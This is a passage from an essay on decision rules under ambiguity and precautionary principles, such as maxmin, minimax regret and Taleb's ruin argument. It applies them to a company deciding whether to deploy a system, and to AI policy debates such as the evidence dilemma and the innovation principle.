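Minimax regret has the odd weakness that adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose the choice is all or nothing again, but there is also a faster version of the system that would gain 30 units per demand if the fault is absent and lose 40 if it is present. If the fault is absent, the company would regret holding by 30 units and deploying the original by 29. If it is present, the company would regret deploying the original by 19 and the faster version by 40. The largest possible regrets are therefore 29 for the original,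 30 for holding and 40 for the faster version. By this rule, the company should now deploy the original system, whereas without the faster version it should hold.

### Averaging cautiously, or not ranking at all

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's *smooth ambiguity* model (2005) requires more than a range of failure probabilities. The company also gives each probability in the range a weight. It then calculates the expected result of deploying under each probability, applies a function that makes bad results count for more, and averages the outputs using the weights.

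Suppose the company gives 98% of the weight to a failure probability of 0 and 2% to a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. The ordinary average is a gain of 0.6 units, so the company deploys. If it counts expected losses double, the result is still a gain of 0.22, so it still deploys. If it counts them three times, the result is −0.16 and it holds back. Epstein and Schneider explain that the model approaches maxmin as this aversion grows without limit.

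The smooth model lets the company be cautious without ignoring everything but the worst case. However, it requires weights over the whole range, which the company said it couldn't supply. Epstein also found that the model's foundations can, oddly, require someone to pay more for a bet on an urn they know nothing about than for one on an urn they know a little about, even if what they know doesn't favour either colour.

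Other theorists do not require a rule to always rank the options. *E-admissibility* permits an option if at least one probability function in the set makes it best. *Maximality* permits an option unless another option is better under every function in the set. In the running example, both rules permit the company either to deploy or to hold.

E-admissibility and maximality can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the company could also hire a supervisor who costs 0.6 units per demand and reduces the loss from a failure to 50,000 units. Deploying with the supervisor is worse than deploying without one if the failure probability is below 12 in a million, and worse than holding if it is above 8 in a million. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so supervised deployment is never best, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative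 is better across the whole range of probabilities.

| Rule | After 10,000 clean demands | What the company must add to the range |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Hold | Nothing |
| Hurwicz | Deploy if the worst case has a weight below 0.05 | The weight |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Hold | Nothing |
| Minimax regret, divisible | Deploy on 5% of demands | Nothing |
| Smooth ambiguity | Depends on the weights and on how much extra losses count | Both |
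| E-admissibility or maximality | Either | A way to choose between permissible options |

The permissive rules reflect how little the range settles, but they would also let the company deploy after one clean demand. The lower limit of the range is 0 from the start, so some probability function favours deploying as long as no failure occurs. While the record stays clean, these rules therefore never require the company to hold, and they stop permitting it to hold once the record reaches about 200,000 demands.

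*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the two approaches. It treats a choice as objectively rational if every function in the set supports it, and as subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. The objective standard doesn't yet give the company an answer. Maxmin does, but only by adding a cautious attitude that someone else could reasonably not share.

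### What can go wrong with maxmin

If the company starts with a vacuous prior, under which the chance of failure could be anything from 0 to 1, maxmin always leads it to hold. No clean record, however long, narrows that range, so the worst case remains a system that fails nearly every time. Raising the reward for a successful demand from 1 unit to 1,000 would not change the decision.

Epstein and Schneider reply to the charge that maxmin is paranoid by pointing out that the theory doesn't require the set to contain every logically possible probability. Someone facing the unknown urn may use probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3, even though the urn could be entirely black. This is a good defence of the formula, but it makes the decision depend on where the person sets the limits.

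Small differences in those limits can reverse the decision. In the two-value version of the example, deploying breaks even at a hazard probability of about 9%. Under maxmin, a committee whose estimates range from 0 to 8% should deploy, and one whose estimates range from 0 to 10% should hold. Adding one member who estimates 10% to the first committee would reverse its decision, and adding twenty more who estimate 1% wouldn't change it back, so whoever appoints the committee may decide the outcome.

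People may also disagree about the limits because they differ in caution, not in how they read the evidence. In maxmin theory, if two people have the same utilities and one's set of probabilities contains the other's, the one with the larger set is by definition more averse to ambiguity. So if a regulator uses a wider range than a developer, no one can tell from their choices alone whether the regulator knows of a problem or is more cautious. They would have to discuss the reasons for each limit.

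One could avoid a sharp boundary by considering every probability function but penalising those far from a best guess. Epstein and Schneider describe a popular version, *multiplier utility*. Most real choices involve no lotteries with known odds, and for these it gives the same results as ordinary expected utility with more aversion to risk. The company still needs a best guess and must also choose the size of the penalty.

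Maxmin is even less helpful when holding has its own danger. Suppose the system would prevent some other harm, and the expected loss from holding could be between 0 and 20 units per demand. The worst case of deploying is a loss of 19, so the company deploys. If someone then argues that the loss from holding could be at most 18, the company holds. The decision depends on which figure the company uses, even though both may be guesses about events that nobody thinks likely. Learning that the system would gain 10 units per demand instead of 1 if it is safe would not change the decision in either case.

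If either choice could end everything, and nobody will cap the probability of either danger below 100%, the two worst cases are equally bad. Maxmin then gives the company no reason to prefer one choice, even if the company has far better evidence about one danger than the other.

### When somebody else sets the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) explain Ellsberg's choices differently in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. Outside the laboratory, people who offer a bet often know something the other side doesn't, or can influence the odds. A buyer of a used car is right to wonder why the owner is selling it. People may bring this habit of suspicion to an urn whose contents nobody can change, where it no longer makes sense.

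Epstein and Schneider reject the idea that the choices Ellsberg described are a mistake. They think it would be irrational for people with poor information to act as if they were well informed. The experiments don't show whether they are right, since the choices fit either a mistake or a rational response to poor information.

When deciding whether to deploy a system, though, it is useful to ask whether anyone could deliberately make failure more likely. An attacker trying to defeat a security system will choose the worst input available, so the system's average performance on random inputs is a poor guide. The timing of a worn bearing's failure, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much damage it would cause. The failure may still be catastrophic, which is a reason to weigh the size of the loss, but not to treat the highest conceivable probability as the true one.

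### Plans that change when the news arrives

Maxmin creates new problems when someone following it expects to learn more before deciding. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe several in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), using an urn with 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

Suppose someone will win $10 if the ball is yellow and may choose either black or red as a second winning colour. If they choose red, they win on 80 of the 120 balls, so the bet is worth $6.67. If they choose black, they win on at least 40 balls but perhaps no more, so the bet could be worth as little as $3.33, and they therefore plan to choose red.

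Now suppose they choose after learning whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they have already won. If it isn't, the chance that it is black could be as low as 1/3, if all eighty uncertain balls are red, and the chance that it is red could be 0, if none are. The worst case is now $3.33 for black and nothing for red, so they choose black. They knew from the start that they would need the second colour only if the ball wasn't yellow, yet learning that it isn't yellow reverses their plan, a reversal known as *dynamic inconsistency*.

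Someone who doesn't foresee the reversal can lose money for nothing. If they are offered black and yellow as fixed winning colours, they might pay a small fee to keep the choice open because they intend to pick red. They then pick black and end up with the bet they could have had without the fee. Someone who does foresee the reversal would pay up to $3.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow, so that they will stick to red.

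A third person might force themselves to carry out the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this person's choice depends on sunk costs. Suppose the prize for yellow has to be bought in advance, and the person buys it at $3 but not at $4. They then learn that the ball isn't yellow, so the prize for yellow can no longer affect what they win. Yet they pick red if they bought the prize and black if they didn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that anyone who sees these consequences should be embarrassed and reconsider the preferences that led to them.

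### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that theorists have long known about these cases and that they reflect a trade-off between desirable goals. No theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people judge each choice only by what can still happen, and never lead them to abandon their plans. Siniscalchi gives up the last requirement and asks people to foresee their own reversals. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that failing to foresee them is irrational, because it can lead to choices that are worse whatever happens.

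On this view, the person who pays not to be told about the yellow ball does so because staying uninformed commits them to red, not because they dislike information. If they could bind themselves to red in advance, they would have no reason to mind being told. Siniscalchi proves more generally that someone who can commit to any plan never does worse by having information, because they can always commit to ignoring it.

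People accept this sort of reasoning from a smoker who throws away a packet of cigarettes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated the comparison and argue that a smoker can't get rid of a craving by thinking about it, whereas people construct a set of probabilities to help them reason and can change it if it works badly. Siniscalchi answers that someone who has thought it through and still has the same preferences has nothing left to correct.

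Unlike a smoker, a company can publish its decision rule before a test and let somebody else enforce it, which removes the motive for refusing the test. But if the company would choose differently after seeing the results, someone will have to explain why it should follow the rule it chose when it knew less.

Dilation can have the same effect, as with the warning lamp whose wiring nobody knows. Suppose the company can buy insurance for $40 that pays $100 if the fault is present. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the fault has a 50% probability, so the insurance is worth $10 more than it costs. Once someone looks, the range widens to 0 to 100% whether the lamp is lit or dark, and under maxmin the company won't buy. If it has to decide after the lamp is switched on, it would pay up to $10 to keep the lamp covered.

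Someone with a single probability never has a motive to avoid free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at such evidence before deciding cannot make that person do worse on average. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that this result does not carry over to imprecise probabilities under the plausible decision rules. They prefer rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes oblige them to. That counts against maxmin, which obliges the company to cover the lamp.

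### Can one choose the set so that plans hold?

Several years before this dispute, Epstein and Schneider (2002) showed in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* how people who follow maxmin can avoid reversals. Their set of probability functions must be *rectangular*. This means that combining any function's probabilities for the next piece of news with any other function's probabilities for what would follow from that news always gives a function that is also in the set. If the set is rectangular and people update every function in it by Bayes' theorem, their later choices agree with their earlier plans.

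The urn shows the problem with this. Under one probability function, there are no red balls, so the chance that the ball isn't yellow is 1/3. Under another, there are no yellow balls, so a ball that isn't yellow has a 1/3 chance of being black. Combining these two probabilities gives black a probability of 1/9, even though 40 of the 120 balls are known to be black. In the full rectangular set, the probability of black ranges from 1/9 to 1.

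With this larger set, the worst case is $0 for red and $3.33 for black, even before any news arrives, so the person plans to choose black and then does so. This removes the reversal, but it also removes the preference for the bet with known odds, which the theory was meant to explain. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should give guidance whatever information turns up, not only when the information suits the set. Epstein and Schneider themselves acknowledge that requiring consistent plans may be limiting. The requirement is easier to accept when it doesn't involve giving up a known frequency, which may be true of many new technologies.

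Hanany and Klibanoff suggest discarding probability functions instead of adding them. After the news, people keep only those that support their original plan. In the urn example with a $3 prize for yellow, they would drop every function that gave red less than a 1/6 chance at the start. This leaves red and black with the same worst case, so they have no reason to switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this distorting one's beliefs. Siniscalchi considers it coherent, since the method's purpose is to carry out the plan, but shares some of their misgivings. The method is uncomfortable for a safety decision because people would use their plan to decide which possibilities to take seriously.

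Giving up complete rankings doesn't by itself stop people from abandoning their plans. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, studied traders who have several priors and cannot rank every option. These traders keep to their plans if they update every prior by Bayes' theorem, but may abandon them under some other updating rules.

### How much would a cautious company pay for more tests?

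In the running example, maxmin gives the company no reason to refuse further free tests. If it runs 240,000 more, for a total of 250,000, and all are clean, the upper limit on the failure probability falls to 8 in a million and every function in the set favours deploying. If there is even one failure, the upper limit stays above break-even and the company does not deploy. The functions all agree on what a clean result means, whatever the true failure probability, whereas in the lamp example they disagreed about whether a light was good or bad news.

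But a company that follows maxmin would pay very little for these tests, even though the rule makes it wait for more evidence. It judges the tests by the most pessimistic function in the set, under which the chance that all of them are clean is only about 1 in 625. Even if they are, the expected gain under this function is just 0.2 units per demand. The tests are therefore worth about 0.0003 units for each demand the system might later handle. With Laplace's prior, which lies in the middle of the set, they would be worth at least 0.024 units, or 75 times as much.

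Further testing may also fail to narrow part of the range. Epstein and Schneider imagine a series of urns that all contain a ball of the same unknown colour, black or white. Each urn also contains either two or six other balls, half of them black and half white, and the number varies unpredictably from urn to urn. If the shared ball is black, an observer can become confident of that after enough draws. But the chance of drawing black from the next urn is still either 2/3, if it has two other balls, or 4/7, if it has six, and the earlier draws don't reveal which. A developer who keeps changing a system may face the same problem, because the record can show what all the versions have in common without narrowing the range due to their differences.

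## Do precautionary norms give better guidance?

Maxmin gives an answer only once someone has settled which probabilities belong in the set. *Precautionary norms*, which call for protective action before anyone has established a danger scientifically, seem to avoid this step. Many environmental laws and treaties include such a norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* has a plural title because people use the name for very different rules. These rules may concern evidence, which option to choose, or who has to prove what.

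### Evidence, choice and proof

The best-known rule about evidence is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this rule, the company in the running example may not ignore the hazard after 10,000 clean demands just because nobody has proved it. But it may still deploy if it thinks the likely gains are worth the risk. The same is true in the terminal and costly-hold variants.

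Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, reports that some critics call weak rules of this kind trivial, because nobody would demand certainty before taking any precaution. But regulators have sometimes come close to demanding certainty. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

A stronger rule about evidence is that regulators should prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Toxicologists similarly divide the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, to set a limit for people. If a regulator divided the break-even probability of 1 in 100,000 by 100, the rule of three would require 30 million demands without a failure. A system that fails once in a million demands is well worth deploying, but it would fail about thirty times in that test.

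Precautionary rules about choice forbid any option that may lead to catastrophe. A strict version by the philosopher Martin Peterson excludes every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. If a system failure would be that bad, the company must hold, no matter how long the system has run without failing. The cruder version of maximin that ignores probabilities also requires this. Peterson's rule requires holding in the terminal variant too. In the costly-hold variant, if holding could also end in catastrophe, the rule excludes both options.

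Rules about proof go back at least to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, it says activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, agreed by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes a "super-strong" version, under which an activity must wait until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Read literally, this requires a 100% probability that no damage will occur, a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

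Most supporters of precautionary norms ask only for proof up to some threshold. The table shows how many clean demands are needed to meet each of several thresholds in the two-value version of the running example.

| Required probability that the hazard is absent | Clean demands needed, starting from a 10% hazard | Clean demands needed, starting from a 50% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 91% (break-even) | 1,100 | 23,000 |
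| 99% | 24,000 | 46,000 |
| 99.9% | 48,000 | 70,000 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

After 10,000 demands without a failure, an assessor who initially gave the hazard a 10% probability now gives it 4%. The developer has not shown with 99% probability that the hazard is absent, and an opponent has not shown that it is likely, so whichever side bears the burden of proof loses. With these payoffs, a 99% standard is too strict, because deploying already gains about half a unit per demand.

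In the costly-hold variant, suppose holding loses 9 units per demand and testing takes as long as real use would. Holding while collecting the 14,000 clean demands still needed to meet the standard would then lose 126,000 units, more than a failure would.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A developer has a motive not to look for dangers if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, and a motive to look for them if it has to show that the product is safe. One proposal is to share the burden, so that opponents must first offer some evidence of serious harm and developers must then supply information about the product. This suits a system with no observed failures, because usually only the developer has the logs.

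### Does a strong rule forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues that the precautionary principle, in its strong versions, should be rejected "because it leads in no direction at all". Every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. The philosopher Neil Manson made a related point about rules that count any possible catastrophe. Nobody can rule out that a precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe in the long run.

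This objection doesn't affect the basic running example, which assumes that holding is harmless, but holding is rarely harmless in real decisions. A hospital that rejects new diagnostic software keeps its old rate of missed diagnoses, and a country that closes its reactors has to get electricity from somewhere else.

When both options are dangerous, it may be unclear which one is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might make no difference, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gave the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17, if the lake dies anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret favors treating it,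 because the largest possible regret is 5 for treating it and 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers leaving it alone the precautionary choice, but someone who cares most about saving the lake could reasonably disagree.

### Peterson's proof

Even a rule that always picks an option may conflict with other principles of rational choice. Peterson published two theorems to this effect in 2006. The first concerns the rule that one should choose whichever of two options is less likely to end in catastrophe, and be indifferent between them if they are equally likely to do so.

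Peterson combined this with three axioms:

- *Dominance*: do not prefer an option if another gives at least as good a result whatever happens.
- *Total order*: rank all the options, with no cycles.
- *Covariance*: everything else being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.

Suppose two systems are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but one is more likely to do its ordinary work well. The precautionary rule requires indifference between them, which conflicts with covariance, since covariance requires preferring the system more likely to work well. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that these two principles conflict even without the other axioms. A defender of precaution can avoid the conflict by dropping the requirement of indifference and letting ordinary benefits break ties.

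That escape doesn't work against the second theorem, which uses a weaker rule. The rule applies only when the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to cause one. Peterson replaced covariance with an *Archimedean* axiom, under which, if ordinary results get worse, some non-negligible reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for it.

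Suppose a company has a fast system and a slower version that is less likely to cause a catastrophe. By the Archimedean axiom, some reduction in danger exactly makes up for the lost speed, and the company is then indifferent between the two. But if that reduction is large enough for the precautionary rule to apply, the company must prefer the slower version.

Boyer-Kassem replies that the axiom assumes ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, which defenders of precaution deny. He also objects that the rule compares only the most likely catastrophe of each option. Someone following it would choose a system with ten possible catastrophes, each with a probability of 2 in a million, over a system with one at 5 in a million, though the first is about four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

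Stewart's version of the theorem avoids both objections. It covers only options with a single catastrophic outcome, and instead of exact compensation it assumes that in at least one pair of options, the notably more dangerous one is acceptable. This assumption directly contradicts the precautionary rule. The proof is so short that it is best read as a choice between accepting a notably greater chance of catastrophe for some benefit, however large, and never accepting one. Stefánsson (2019) says in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that most defenders accept some such trade-offs because they don't want to be absolutists, and proves further results of this kind.

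Boyer-Kassem raises another objection, which Stewart's theorem addresses less well. Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, but on one influential view precaution matters most when that list is incomplete. The damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for example, came as a surprise. Stewart doubts that a precautionary principle has any interesting use without at least a rough list of outcomes. That doubt is reasonable when it comes to choosing between options, but people can still prepare for surprises, for instance by making sure they can switch the system off.

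Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. A company could first discard the options that E-admissibility excludes and then use a cautious rule to choose among the rest. If the cautious rule is to compare worst cases, the company in the running example still holds until it has about 200,000 clean demands, as under maxmin.

### When is it reasonable to look only at the worst case?

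Another way to repair the principle is to say when it applies. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold. The first three come from John Rawls's work on justice, and Gardiner added the last:

- The decision-makers have no probabilities, or very insecure ones.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
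- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes, whereas the guaranteed minimum is acceptable.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner gives up a little money, which matters relatively little, to avoid losing everything in a fire.

In the running example, the company has only a range for the failure probability, so the first condition holds. But it cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, because holding earns nothing and a million successful demands would earn a million units, enough to pay for ten failures. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply, so the company can weigh gains against losses. In the terminal variant, the extra income matters little compared with survival and the outcome of a failure is unacceptable, so the company should hold as long as the threat is realistic. In the costly-hold variant, holding may itself lead to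 an unacceptable outcome. There is then no acceptable minimum, and the principle again doesn't apply.

Gardiner's principle avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes by giving no answer in the cases that cause it. A narrow principle can still be useful, but it leaves the hardest decisions to some other rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about central cases. It argues that several precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

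### Can the cure pass the same test as the disease?

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to account for the dangers of precautions as well as the dangers they are meant to prevent. His basic rule is to take a precaution when there is enough knowledge to support the threat of a harm. Each version of the rule specifies the harm, the level of knowledge and the precaution. A version is *consistent* only if it doesn't also recommend against its own precaution. Steel's *efficiency* requirement then selects the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

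Steel suggests choosing a safety target first and then requiring as little evidence of danger as consistency allows. In the running example, suppose the target is that no failure probability in the range should lead to an expected loss. Holding meets this target, and so does deploying with a supervisor who reduces the loss from a failure to 4,000 units. Even at 2 failures in 10,000 demands, the company would then gain about 0.2 units per demand before paying the supervisor. If the supervisor costs less than 0.2 units per demand, supervised deployment is the more efficient precaution. Steel's approach is an improvement on rules that treat stopping as the only precaution.

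In the terminal variant, the supervisor helps only by preventing failures, since no one would be left to benefit from a smaller loss. If no supervisor can reliably prevent failures, the company has to hold off on deploying the system.

In the costly-hold variant, deploying and holding could each lead to disaster, so a rule triggered by the mere possibility of disaster would support both holding and deploying. Steel would require stronger evidence of danger, such as a known mechanism, until only one of the two dangers qualifies. The company would then hold if engineers know how the system could fail and the danger of holding is only speculative, and deploy if the reverse is true.

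Raising the standard of evidence does produce an answer, but it may favour whichever danger people have studied more. A well-understood risk of one in a million could count while a poorly understood risk of 5% does not. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, raising the standard will exclude both or neither, and the company will still have to compare the dangers' size and likelihood.

### The ruin argument

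Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, restrict precaution to *ruin*, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, on the scale of a whole society or the planet. Their main argument is about repetition. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the probability of ruin within *n* exposures is

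1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which approaches 1 as *n* grows. A risk of 1 in 10,000 seems small, but after 10,000 exposures the probability of ruin is 63%, and after 46,000 it is 99%. Anyone who accepts such a risk once because it is small has the same reason to accept it again. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

A failure probability of 1 in a million per demand counted as safe in the basic example, but in the terminal variant it gives a 63% chance of ending everything over a million demands. A developer would have to argue that the system cannot fail in this way at all, or that it will face very few demands.

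The conclusion is too strong, however, when people are unsure whether the risk exists. Suppose there is a 4% probability that a system can cause ruin. Using it forever then carries a 4% probability of ruin, not 100%. Ruin also isn't inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with each exposure, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. These risks may still be unacceptable, but repetition alone doesn't show that they are.

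Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any non-zero probability of ruin then gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this means a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin has the same expected harm as a 50% chance. If both deploying and holding back carry some chance of ruin, the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer option.

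One solution is to compare the chances of ruin first and consider ordinary benefits only to break a tie. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson 2024) discusses such a model, which satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, which lets large benefits compensate for tiny risks. But exact ties are rare. Someone who followed the model strictly would give up any ordinary benefit, including a cure for cancer, to reduce the chance of ruin by one in a trillion.

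Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis by reserving precaution for harm that can spread through the whole system. The harm from crossing a road is local because one pedestrian's mistake endangers only that person and doesn't make others repeat it. For small amounts of nuclear power, they accept cost-benefit analysis because an accident would also be local, but they want severe limits on genetically modified crops because these can spread uncontrollably. The company in the basic running example can recover from a failure, so Taleb and colleagues would let it weigh costs and benefits.

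The distinction is useful because engineers can often find out whether a failure could spread even when they don't know what would start it. They can also prevent a failure from spreading, for example by keeping copies of a system separate so that a failure in one cannot trigger failures in the others.

It is disputed whether genetically modified crops could cause global ruin. The sceptics' website The NESS (2014) objects that there is no scientific reason to think transferred genes are inherently risky, and that the precautionary argument against the crops still depends on how dangerous one judges particular crops to be. It adds that a ban would mean relying more on other technologies, which may be riskier. Taleb and colleagues compare the claim that such crops prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is fair if there are safer ways to feed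 people, but it doesn't help when withholding a system might also cause ruin.

They distrust clean records for much the same reason as Popper, but go further and say that surviving many trials does not show that the next one is safe. But they also rely heavily on one clean record. They write that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so we can treat the risk from such variations as practically zero. Believers in the anthropic shadow reject this inference, since nobody could have observed the Earth failing to survive. If survival does count as evidence, a long enough record of a new technology must also be some evidence that it is safe.

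### Which dangers are credible enough?

Every revised precautionary norm covers only "realistic", "plausible" or "genuine" threats. Without such a condition, anyone could stop a project by imagining a disaster. Taleb and colleagues discuss the complaint that their reasoning would make us act as if the Loch Ness monster existed, and they answer that the monster could harm only people at the lake. But a monster that could destroy the world would pass their test of scale, and the reason to ignore it would be that nobody has any evidence for it.

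The most obvious threshold is a minimum probability, but if people can't agree on a probability, they can't agree on whether it is above the minimum. Small risks also add up. If the company ignores every failure mode with a probability below 1 in a million per demand, fifty such modes could together have a probability of nearly 5 in 100,000, almost five times the break-even probability.

A norm that calls for precaution only when there is a known mechanism of harm does not require a probability. It would require a specific account of how the controller could fail, not just a vague suspicion. Testers can also check a specific account, which makes a clean result much more informative. However, the norm misses dangers whose mechanism is not yet known. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed as safe until chemists worked out what they did to ozone.

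Partial precedent is a broader test. A danger meets it if a similar system has failed in a similar way, or if each step of the feared accident has happened somewhere, though never all together. The ethicist David Resnik includes precedent and analogy among the signs that a threat is plausible, along with coherence, explanatory power, precision and simplicity. He also says a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Precedent can justify concern about a failure that nobody can yet test for, such as one that occurs only at full scale. But people will disagree about which cases are similar, as Knight saw, and an entirely new danger may have no precedent.

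These tests work better if the evidence they require depends on the proposed remedy. An analogy may be enough to justify a week of extra testing, but not a permanent ban. The economist Alan Randall builds this into a precautionary principle that relates the strength of the evidence to the seriousness of the threat and the power of the remedy. He would accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. This is sensible for a hazard that people can investigate, but if no test could detect the hazard, it means spending money without learning anything.

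The standard of evidence must not keep falling as the alleged harm grows, because that leads to *Pascal's mugging*. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return, or threatens an enormous harm if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep raising the stakes. If the probability you assign to the claim doesn't fall as fast as the stakes rise, handing over the wallet eventually has the higher expected value.

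A similar trick would work on the company. If someone claims that a failure would lose 10¹⁵ units instead of 100,000, the break-even probability falls to 1 in 10¹⁵. At a million demands a day, the company would need about 8 million years of failure-free operation to satisfy the rule of three. Someone else could just as easily claim that holding back the system would lose 10¹⁸ units, and the company would then have to deploy.

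One defence is to require a mechanism or a precedent before considering the size of the harm. Another is to limit how bad any outcome can be rated, and a third is to give more extravagant claims a lower probability. The first is the easiest to apply in public, because an official can ask for reasons without having to quantify how bad the end of the world would be, but it means ignoring some dangers that may turn out to be real.

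Enormous stakes alone don't make a warning a case of Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger has no evidence and relies entirely on the size of the threat. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 3%. If someone has good reasons to give a disaster a 3% chance, ordinary prudence justifies concern, so the warning should be judged by how good those reasons are.

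### Acting before the evidence in AI policy

Governments face this problem with AI because the technology may change faster than researchers can study its effects. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

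Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose regulating first in ways that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register models and allow independent risk assessments, and protecting whistleblowers.

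This is a good response to failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, because it makes them more likely to be detected. It also puts the burden of producing information on those who can do so most easily. It helps less with a failure that cannot occur before full-scale use, or with one that nobody would survive. The historical comparison also has limits. Some industries asked for more evidence in bad faith, but that doesn't show that the evidence on a particular AI risk is already good enough.

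Opponents of early regulation want the burden of proof to fall on those who would restrict a technology. Castro and McLaughlin, writing in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. In a passage borrowed from Adam Thierer, they say that innovation should continue unless there is a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and that people can deal with any problems later. Kaivanto calls this a mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle.

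In the basic running example, people can still deal with problems after a failure, though they lose 100,000 units. In the terminal variant, a failure leaves no opportunity to do so. Dealing with problems later is therefore a reasonable policy for an AI product whose mistakes are visible and reversible, but it assumes that people can tell in advance which products those are.

Both the precautionary principle and the opposing innovation principle have weaker versions that are easier to reconcile. The innovation principle, which a group of European companies has promoted since 2013, asks the European Union to assess how each new rule would affect innovation. According to Kaivanto, it guided the EU's AI Act throughout its development. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of both principles require governments to consider the losses from wrongly stopping a technology and from wrongly allowing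 it. If one expected loss is much larger, governments should act now to avoid it. If the two are closer, they should wait and monitor, perhaps while developers try the technology under supervision.

The middle option disappears when the evidence can't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, or when people don't trust the scientists who produce it. In Kaivanto's model, each group then tries to avoid whichever error it thinks has the larger expected loss. In the running example, someone who gives the hazard a 10% probability puts the expected loss at 0.81 units per demand for wrongly holding and 0.9 for wrongly deploying, so they want to stop the system. Someone who gives it a 5% probability puts the losses at about 0.86 and 0.45, so they want to deploy it. Kaivanto expects this disagreement to polarise society.

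## Does deploying in stages solve the problem?

People who disagree about how dangerous a system is may still agree on a small trial. In *staged deployment*, a company expands use in steps, taking each one only if the earlier ones went well. The company doesn't have to settle in advance whether the system is safe. But a good system earns less while its use is small, so going slowly is worth the lost income only if the company learns something in time to act on it.

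### What is waiting worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that leaving it alone for now has extra value, because people may learn more about what the land is worth and can then still choose either way. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Economists call this extra value the *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, a commitment that cannot be undone, and a chance to learn more.

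In the two-value version of the running example, deploying gains 0.9 units per demand if the hazard is absent and loses 9 if it is present. Suppose the company gives the hazard a 5% probability and expects two periods of a million demands each. It cannot withdraw the system once deployed. After the first period, a laboratory will report for certain whether the hazard is present.

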